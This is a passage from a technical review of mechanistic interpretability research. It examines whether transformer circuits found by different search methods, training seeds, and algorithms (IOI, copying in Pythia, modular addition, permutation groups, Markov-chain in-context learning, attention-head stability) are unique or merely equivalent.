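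Chen and colleagues give two reasons for thinking the core isn't essential. The first is that the full model still gets at least 99.8% of sentences right when they cut any one of the three edges. But cutting any two reduces accuracy to about 31%. This is strange for three links in a chain, because one cut already breaks the chain and a second would normally add little. The result needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

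Their second reason is that splitting IOI by the order of the names let them avoid all three edges. In one half, the sentences look like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and in the other they start with "John and Mary". For each half, they found sparse circuits that worked well without the core. However, splitting the task also makes it much easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the first half and always the second name in the other. A circuit can get every sentence right by position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these circuits don't show that the core is dispensable for IOI.

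### Whether the search finds a circuit or builds one

The main objection to results like these is that a trained mask may produce a solution that the intact model doesn't use. The mask can't change any weights, but it has $2^{32{,}500}$ possible combinations of edges, and gradient descent selects for any combination that gives right answers. Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. A successful search therefore doesn't show that training created a mechanism in the model.

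The three-edge circuit looks like an example. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, it attends to the right name and lowers that name's logit. The three-edge circuit gives the head no input for its query or key, so it attends equally to every position. If it still lowers the logits of the names it reads, it will lower the wrong name's logit more, because the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. This would explain how a head that normally lowers the right name's logit can produce that name 86.7% of the time. The mask would have made the head's output depend on how often each name occurs, which isn't how the full model uses it.

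Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Their best evidence is the completeness test, in which removing the edges of either of the two IOI circuits from the full model lowers accuracy to about 46%. If a circuit were an artefact of the mask, removing its edges shouldn't matter much.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Completeness is a term in the loss, so the search selects circuits that pass the test. A circuit also needs very few edges to pass. In Chen and colleagues' results, removing just two of the core edges ruins the model's performance, and all 20 circuits contain the whole core. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the other 900 or so edges in each circuit.

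The completeness result counts against the idea that the circuits are independent. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. If the intact model could do IOI through either circuit, it should still answer correctly, as in Wang and colleagues' toy model with two circuits. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when everything else is set to zero.

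Other search methods give more support for a common structure. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with the goal of only getting the task right, all runs shared 35 edges, out of an average of 320 per circuit. When the goal was to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, all runs shared 226 out of 499. Chen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the second goal makes the search keep edges unrelated to the task. But that goal also leaves less room for shortcuts that happen to produce the right name, so it may keep the search closer to what the model does.

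This objection doesn't apply to ACDC, because ACDC doesn't train a mask. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested heads, its circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of those, about half, appeared in every run. Edge attribution patching gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences, but those circuits performed poorly on IOI.

How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute over a method whose interventions may activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model normally works. Its defenders answered that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Chen and colleagues could make the same defence, but it wouldn't support their stronger claim that the model normally uses many circuits at once.

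### The argument from counting circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They treat each edge's effect on the logits as a fixed vector, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. Because of superposition, in which a model packs many signals into the same dimensions, different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum.

Their proof counts circuits and possible outputs. A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. Suppose we record each circuit's effect on a test set as $D$ numbers, one for every logit we track on every sentence, and no edge changes any of these numbers by more than $B$. We can then divide the range of possible effects into at most

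$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

cells of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, and to this approximation their logits differ by at most $\delta$. If there are far more circuits than cells, some pair in the same cell will also have few edges in common. A small enough difference in logits can't change the model's answer, provided that the right answer leads by a sufficient margin.

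The argument doesn't establish its conclusion for GPT-2 small. The proof counts only one edge per head and one per MLP, or 156 in total, so there are fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. The number of cells, $K$, is at least $2^D$. If we track only the logits of the two names, $D$ reaches 156 with 78 sentences. With that many sentences or more, there are more cells than circuits, so the proof no longer shows that two circuits must share a cell.

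Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could be wrong. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues assume that the logits of every pruned model stay close to those of the full model, which is most of what they need to prove. They also assume that the effects of edges add up near the full model's normal state, although their circuits remove about 97% of the edges. The argument helps explain why many circuits might exist, but the case for real models depends on the experiments.

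### Disjoint sets of neurons in two-hop questions

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small preprint, tests every subset of a small group of neurons instead of training a mask. It uses questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model must first identify the main character (Simba) and then the killer (Scar).

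For each multi-step question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model is given only the first step. In one example, the first step was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the intervention made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the intervention switched the preferred answer in this way for 28 of 32 questions, while intervening on 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then repeated the intervention with all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

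| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Smallest subset that does so | Questions with disjoint subsets that each do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate answer. Of the 15 questions where this gap was less than 4, 13 had disjoint subsets that could each change the answer, compared with only 4 of the 13 questions where it was 4 or more. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results and the questions also differ in other ways.

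Disjoint subsets that each change the answer don't have to carry out different computations. Several neurons may be pushing in the same direction, like the six interchangeable neurons in the earlier example. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer changes once the total exceeds the gap. If the effects added exactly, two disjoint subsets could each change the answer only if the whole group's effect were more than twice the gap, which is easier when the gap is small. The typical effect was 1.5 times the gap in Qwen and 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other two models, which fits the smaller number of disjoint subsets in Qwen.

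These subsets also aren't circuits in the usual sense, because Yavuz shows that changing them is enough to overturn an answer, but not that they could produce the right answer with everything else ablated. Some of the effect is general disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also lowered the gap considerably. Still, the results show that more than one group of neurons can change a real model's answer.

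### Alternative circuits and backup heads

Chen and colleagues distinguish their alternative circuits from the backup name movers in GPT-2 small and from the hydra effect, in which later parts of a model compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Both appear only after an ablation, whereas alternative circuits should all be active during normal operation, and each should be able to do the task while the others are intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the hydra effect and interchangeable circuits, which it treats as versions of a single mechanism.

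In these experiments, it is hard to tell alternative circuits from backups that take over only after damage. To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues set every edge outside it to zero, which is far more damage than Wang and colleagues did when they ablated three name movers. If a circuit left out the edges that the main name movers need, the backups might take over inside it, and the circuit would seem to be an alternative that had been there all along. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure what each circuit's heads contribute in the undamaged model.

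Both kinds of redundancy matter for studying retraining. Two searches of the same GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit, with no penalty on overlap, find circuits that share only 18.5% of their edges. If circuits from two separately trained models also overlapped by 18.5% after their heads were matched, this would be no evidence that retraining had changed anything. Researchers first need to repeat the search several times within each model to learn how much disagreement comes from the search alone.

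## The view that different circuits carry out one mechanism

Two searches of the same model can find circuits that share few edges, as with the low-overlap IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. According to the fourth view, these differences are superficial because the circuits are interchangeable members of one class, and only the class is unique.

This view has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the circuits are interchangeable, meaning each gives the right answers on inputs researchers used to find another. In the strong version, they also carry out the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps. The strong version doesn't follow from the weak one, because a circuit that recalls memorised sums can give the same answers as one that adds digit by digit.

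### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the weak version on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target, which is the kind of copying induction heads do. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they appear in the model's training text. A fifth condition mixes the bands in proportion to word frequency. The rule is the same in every condition, and the researchers matched word lengths across bands, so the conditions differ mainly in word frequency.

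The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched three times per condition, using new words each time, producing 75 circuits. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right, but the smallest got only 30% to 67% right.

The circuits show some signs of specialisation, but the difference between bands is tiny compared with the variation among circuits found by repeated searches of a single band. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tend to be larger.

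To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the core, the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions. They then added edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. They kept only the selected edges, because keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

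| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the same band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The gain on other bands is 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band, while adding the same number of random edges gains only 1 to 3 points. The researchers describe the added edges as those found for one band only, but they seem to have added everything in the band's circuit outside the core. The gain on the same band matches the entire gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models, and edges unique to one band would be unlikely to close that gap so exactly every time. If so, the result shows that whole circuits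 transfer but is little evidence about the unique edges.

In the four larger models, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits therefore work almost as well without the edges found for only one or two conditions. Most of the unique edges look like noise from the search, since only 1% to 2% of them appear in all three searches of their band, compared with 57% to 82% of core edges.

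The shared edges also look like a known mechanism, the two-step induction circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target, as induction heads should. In the models above 70 million parameters, the keys of such heads depend more strongly on earlier previous-token heads than the keys of other heads in the same layers do, which matches the wiring of that circuit.

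Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so no independent second circuit took over. For this task, one mechanism with extra components that vary between circuits fits the evidence better than several separate circuits.

Transfer was high on average, but there was an exception in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits for the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges of the smaller ones. That explanation is plausible, but the lower score still means that a common-word circuit can't fully replace a rare-word one.

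The researchers repeated the main tests on verb agreement, where a model must choose "is" or "are" to match the subject even when a nearer noun has the opposite number. They extracted another 75 circuits from the same five models. Among the three bands with matched word lengths, the gain on other bands was 94% to 99% of the gain on the same band. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The lopsided transfer ran the other way in four of the five models.

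### Why transfer doesn't settle the algorithm

To find out whether these tests would have detected two mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy what came next. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised.

Seven models learned both rules. In six, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that the table depended on MLPs. The researchers then extracted circuits from these six in the usual way. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and adding edges from one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

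This shows that the tests can detect a real difference, but an easy one. The two rules have different right answers, so a circuit that can't read the table will fail on the second rule. Two mechanisms that give the same answers are harder to tell apart. If a model used memorised sums for common numbers and digit-by-digit addition for rare ones, the second circuit could also work on common numbers, and it would then pass the transfer test despite using a different algorithm.

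Interchange interventions could help test this view because they change a computation partway through. The researchers took the residual stream at the end of one prompt, inserted it into another prompt, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time for every pair of different bands. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands.

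But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was usually very late (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). By then the stream probably contains the answer, so the swap would transfer it however the model had found it. The result shows that the model writes its answer in the same format for rare and common words. A swap at an earlier step, such as the output of the previous-token heads, would be better evidence about the algorithm.

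The researchers did find one difference in processing. Predictions settle later for rare words, at about 78% to 90% of the model's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The researchers don't know why. One mechanism could take longer on unfamiliar input, or later layers could be doing additional work.

They distinguish instability in the search, several equally good circuits, and several independent pathways in the model. They say their evidence directly supports the first two and is only consistent with the third. The study covers one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so the study could not detect two bands using the same edge at different positions. A check with edge attribution patching selected quite different edges, but each circuit again had little advantage on its own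 band (at most 4.6 points).

All the comparisons are within one trained model. They suggest that different searches can find circuits that overlap little but carry out the same mechanism, but they don't show that another training run would learn that mechanism.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

To compare two separately trained models, we would normally have to work out both algorithms first. Sun and Toneva propose a way to avoid this (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares sets of possible implementations instead of particular circuits, so it allows for different circuits carrying out the same algorithm.

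Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so their method, Congruity, samples a few. It assumes that changing components outside a model's circuit leaves the algorithm intact. For two models $h_1$ and $h_2$, each round has four steps:

1. Make two variants of $h_1$ by altering components that the task doesn't depend on, and do the same for $h_2$.
2. Record the hidden activations of all four variants on a set of inputs.
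3. Check whether a variant of $h_1$ is at least as close to the other variant of $h_1$ as to a variant of $h_2$. If so, add 1 to the score $s$.
4. Make the same check starting from $h_2$, and again add 1 if its own variant is at least as close.

After $n$ rounds, the result is

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models' activations are indistinguishable, each check is like a coin toss, so on average $s$ equals $n$ and congruity is 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, $s$ equals $2n$ and congruity is 0. For example, 50 rounds give 100 checks, and congruity is 0.9 if a model's own variant is closer in 55 of them and 0.1 if it is closer in 95.

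The distance between two sets of activations $H_1$ and $H_2$ is the error that remains after the best linear translation, in whichever direction is worse:

$$d(H_1, H_2) = \max\left(\min_{A} \|AH_1 - H_2\|,\; \min_{B} \|H_1 - BH_2\|\right)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ may be any matrices that don't lengthen a vector. These include rotations, so rotating a model's residual stream doesn't change the distance. Congruity therefore avoids one of the main problems in comparing separate runs, and it doesn't require matching individual heads.

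Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task for which they knew the algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four of which first sort the list. One of these then compares neighbouring numbers, while another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for duplicates without sorting. Sun and Toneva turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

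Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The method therefore distinguished equally accurate models by how they worked, and it gave intermediate scores to algorithms that shared a first step. However, each variant was trained to respond to interventions in the same way as its original, which may have made the variants more alike than independently trained models with the same algorithm.

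Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of the IOI circuit in these families. Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why two pairs scored higher than expected: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small.

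The IOI result is weaker than it looks from the numbers because the two families differ in more than their algorithms. They also have different training data and position encodings, either of which could make activations harder to translate. With only two families, we can't separate these effects from the effect of the algorithm. A much better test would compare two runs of a single recipe that had learned different algorithms.

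Middling scores are also hard to interpret. The congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech was 0.48, slightly above the average for different sorting algorithms. Sun and Toneva read such scores as degrees of similarity, which seems reasonable, but no particular value separates "same" from "different".

### What the theorems assume

Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that connect the distance between two algorithms, $D$, to the distance between two models' activations, $r$. $D$ is how far an implementation of one algorithm can be from the nearest implementation of the other. The bounds rest on these assumptions:

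- A linear map can recover the model's output from each layer's activations, and each layer's activations from the output, with an error below $\delta_1$ for the first model and $\delta_2$ for the second.
- The outputs of the two models differ by less than $\Delta$ on the task.
- A small change in a circuit causes a proportionally small change in activations, by a factor of at most $L$.
- The distance between two implementations depends only on certain observable parts of the circuit, which one can recover from the activations with an error below $\omega$.

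The bounds are then

$$\frac{r - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + r + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how far apart two implementations of the same algorithm can be.

The upper bound is always at least $\kappa_1 + \kappa_2$, even if the two models have identical activations. This view is motivated by algorithms that have many different implementations, but for those algorithms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are large, so the bound can't be used to show that the two models' algorithms match.

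The lower bound has a more serious problem. A lemma in the paper's appendix states that $r$ is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$ under the first two assumptions, because one can translate the first model's activations into its output, treat this as the second model's output, and translate that into the second model's activations. The left-hand side of the bound is therefore never positive. As stated, the bound establishes only that a distance can't be negative, so it can't show that two algorithms differ, and the case for Congruity depends on the experiments.

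### Two ways to add on a circle

The small networks that add modulo 113 are a good test case for what counts as the same algorithm, because we can write down what they compute. Such a network represents the number $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a learned frequency. It then has to combine the points for $a$ and $b$, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of doing so.

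The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates, which adds the two angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos \frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin \frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The average lies on the line at half the angle of the sum, so later layers can double the angle and recover $a+b$. But its distance from the centre depends on $a-b$, which has nothing to do with the answer. The logits for a candidate answer $c$ are proportional to

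$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a clock face, where addition is modulo 12, 2 + 4 and 0 + 6 both equal 6. The clock algorithm gives both sums the same logits, but the pizza algorithm does not. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge, which leaves a strong signal. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, so the signal vanishes. With 113 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, so the pizza algorithm still ranks the right answer first. For some pairs, though, the right answer leads by very little unless the network also uses other frequencies.

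Zhong and colleagues linked the two algorithms to a difference in architecture. A head with uniform attention gives every position equal weight, so it can only average its inputs. With learned attention, one input can control how much of another the head copies, which allows the head to multiply inputs.

In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, however, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with uniform attention and networks with learned attention use the same algorithm in practice. They group all the neurons that belong to one learned representation and study the shape their activations form, rather than interpreting neurons one at a time. Across hundreds of circuits, they report that the two architectures produce shapes with equivalent topology and geometry.

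*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 3 on division by 5. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons with frequency 15 raises the scores of answers about $59/15 \approx 3.93$ apart. Other groups raise the scores of answers with different spacings, and the right answer is the one whose score every group raises.

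These two arguments unify the algorithms in different ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the trained networks' representations have the same shape. If they are right, real networks differ less than the clock and pizza formulas suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* accepts that low-level differences exist but treats them as unimportant at a higher level of description. Both arguments can be right, but only the first would show that researchers were wrong to predict that the two kinds of network would behave differently.

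### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix $\rho$ and give a candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})$$

The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. Addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine in the clock formula.

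In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues gave a rival account of networks trained on the same problem, in which neurons track which coset a permutation belongs to. A coset is a certain kind of subset, such as all the permutations that move item 1 to place 3. If $b$ moves item 1 to place 3, and $a$ moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then doing $b$ and then $a$ moves item 1 to place 5. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined permutation.

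The two accounts overlap. A permutation can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if it moves item 1 to place 3, and a 0 there if it doesn't. A neuron that detects this coset therefore also represents one entry of the matrix. Combining the two facts about places 3 and 5 computes one term in the product of two such matrices. Both accounts predict a correlation between neurons and matrix entries, so finding one doesn't show which account is right. To tell them apart, researchers have to test how the network combines these quantities by changing some of them and observing which answers change.

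### Two mechanisms for learning from context

Some circuits differ too much to be reasonably described as carrying out one mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ ten-state chains, and the model had to predict the next state.

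There are two good ways to do this. The first uses an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and estimate what usually follows. This works even for chains that the model has never seen. The second identifies which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence, then recalls that chain's probabilities from the weights. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit for the second method a task recognition head. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, averages these vectors, and uses the average $\varphi_n$ together with the current state $s_n$ to make a prediction $\hat\pi_n$:

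$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

An intervention supports this account. When Gibson and colleagues replaced $\varphi_n$ for a sequence from one chain with its value for a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the other chain. The second attention layer focuses on the matching positions in the induction circuit, but attends across the entire sequence in the task recognition circuit.

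The models learned to recognise the training chains when there were few of them, and learned induction when there were many. The switch came at around 94 chains, and near that number the random seed alone could determine which they learned. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with 94 chains, changing only the seed. Some formed an induction circuit fairly early, while others still had none after 50,000 training steps. Very few ended up in between.

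They explain the split as a race between the circuits. The circuit that first makes better predictions gains influence over the output, which reduces the training signal to the other. To test this, they slowed the induction circuit's learning without changing the architecture, and the boundary moved to about twice as many chains. Giving the model a direct signal of which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorisation, moved the boundary about tenfold.

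A model can change mechanisms during a single training run. With more than 94 but fewer than roughly 7,000 chains, models first learned induction and later drifted towards recognition.

This is clear evidence that the same recipe can lead to different mechanisms, although it comes from tiny models on an artificial task. The two circuits compute different functions, because only induction works on unfamiliar chains, unlike the clock and pizza algorithms, whose answers match on every sum. But Gibson and colleagues also show, in a simplified model, that an encode-and-average circuit can generalise as well as an induction head under some conditions. So two quite different mechanisms could in principle give the same answers even on new chains.

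### How widely to draw the class

This view can't be wrong if any redescription is allowed. Sun and Toneva prove that two models with the same outputs on a task always share an interpretation if we can choose any level of description. The simplest choice is to describe each model as one step from input to output. The models are identical under that description, so calling the mechanism unique means only that they give the same answers.

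Restricting the comparison to one-to-one maps between activations doesn't help either. Such a map can pack several numbers into one, for instance by interleaving their digits, so that 0.13 and 0.24 become 0.1234. Sun and Toneva use such maps to show that any two circuits for the same function count as relabellings of each other, as long as each has at least one unused variable. Nothing in a transformer could read information stored this way, so a match of this kind is no evidence of how either model works.

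A mechanism can also be described at many intermediate levels. The table below gives the number of mechanisms for addition modulo 113 at several levels of description, for networks that follow the clock or pizza formula exactly and use a single frequency.

| What a description has to specify | Number of different mechanisms |
|---|---|
| The answers | 1 |
| That the network places numbers on a circle | 1 |
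| Whether it multiplies or averages the points | 2 |
| The frequency as well | 112 |

Even the total of 112 depends on what counts as relabelling. It assumes that we may relabel only heads and neurons. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns a circuit with one frequency into a circuit with any other frequency. If we may also relabel the inputs in this way, the 56 frequencies become one and the total falls to 2.

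None of these levels is correct for every purpose, but some are more informative than others. A useful class should let us predict what its members will do in situations we didn't use to define it. If we know that a network follows the pizza formula, we can predict that its logits will be weak for some pairs of numbers, but we need the frequency $k$ to predict which pairs. With $k = 1$, the points for 0 and 56 are almost opposite, so the signal for 0 + 56 falls to about 1% of its maximum. With $k = 2$, they almost coincide, and the signal is nearly at full strength. These differences matter for predicting where the network will be least confident, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether it can add.

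Several restrictions keep the class from including everything. Researchers can fix the intermediate steps before they compare models, and allow only simple translations between activations, such as the linear ones in Congruity. They can also require two circuits to respond the same way when corresponding steps are changed. Such a test is much stricter than checking for the same answers on ordinary inputs, and it can distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The method should also be able to detect a difference when there is one, which is why the six hand-written algorithms and the two-rule task are valuable.

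The copying circuits in Pythia have passed only some of these tests. They usually work on each other's inputs, and they share a core that resembles the induction circuit. A stricter test would be to take two circuits with low overlap from the same model and make the same change to the previous-token heads in each. If the circuits carry out the same algorithm, both should copy the same wrong word.

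## Whether heads and circuits reappear when training is repeated

The most direct way to test whether a circuit reappears is to retrain a model with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and often the order of the training examples. Any difference that remains after we discount relabelling must come from chance during training.

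Several studies have repeated training, mostly with models no larger than GPT-2 small, and found that similar parts tend to reappear at similar depths. There is much less evidence that whole circuits reappear, with the same parts connected in the same way.

### Matching heads across 1,210 models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. They trained 26 kinds of GPT-style model. Of these, 24 have two, four or eight layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of the 24 have no MLPs. Half use Adam, the standard optimiser (a rule for updating the weights), and half use AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They trained each of these 24 kinds 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two kinds are GPT-2 small with each optimiser,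 which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

To score a head, they compared its attention pattern with the patterns of all heads in the same layer of another run, kept the best match, and averaged over runs:

$$s_{ij}^{n} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_i(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\right), \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_j\, s_{ij}^{n}$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $i$ on prompt $p$, written as a single list of numbers, and $A_j^{n}(p)$ is the pattern of head $j$ in run $n$. The cosine is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if the two heads never attend to the same position. $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $N$ is the number of runs. Relabelling doesn't affect attention patterns, so they can be compared across runs.

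In an eight-layer model with MLPs and eight heads per layer, the average stability score was 1.0 in layer 1, about 0.70 in layer 5, and higher again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model. But the effect of depth is hard to isolate at 12 layers because the 12-layer models were also trained on a different, larger dataset.

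The low scores in the middle layers don't mainly come from heads moving to another layer. When Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match any head in the other run, the scores rose only slightly. Most matches were still in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than heads elsewhere did.

### What the stability score can hide

Bali and colleagues' score doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, and they argue that this makes one-to-one matching unnecessary. But two heads can share the same best match, so a head with no counterpart of its own can still score well, as in the earlier example with two previous-token heads.

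A bigger problem is that we don't know how unrelated heads would score. Choosing the best of several candidates always raises the average. As a hypothetical example, suppose the similarities between unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The best of eight candidates would then average 0.73, which is higher than the real score in layer 5, and the best of 16 would average 0.76. Without a baseline for unrelated heads, we can't tell how much of the 0.70 reflects heads that really correspond.

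As something close to a baseline, Bali and colleagues measured how similar the heads in one layer of a single run are to each other. This similarity is highest in the early and late layers, which also have the highest stability. If all eight heads in a layer had the same pattern, every head would have a perfect match in every other run, and the layer would score 1.0 even though no individual head was identifiable. The lower stability in the middle layers may therefore partly mean that heads there are more distinctive, not that training reproduces them less well.

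Shared attention to the first token could also inflate the scores. If two heads each put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% on different tokens, their similarity is about 0.94, even though everything useful the heads do may depend on that 20%.

Prompt length matters for a similar reason. Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in long prompts. But some of the fall comes from the measure itself. For example, if one head always attends to the first token and another to the previous token, they must agree at the first two positions, because a token can't attend to later ones, and they disagree everywhere else. Their similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is $2/n$, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for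 fifty.

The score also doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, so it could match a name mover with a negative name mover, which attends to the same name but has the opposite effect on that name's logit. A high score doesn't establish what the head does or which other components it is connected to, so it meets neither condition for a role-preserving isomorphism.

### Weight decay, important heads and the residual stream

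The comparison of optimisers is more informative because it uses the same measure for both. AdamW clearly raised head stability in all the models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but made little difference in the shallower ones with MLPs. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimiser. How well heads reproduce therefore seems to depend on training settings that barely affect performance, so a result from one training setup may not hold for another.

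Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, although it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. AdamW uses weight decay to limit the growth of weights, so the improvement fits their explanation. But weight decay could also make all the heads in a layer more alike, which would raise the stability score without making any particular head easier to reproduce.

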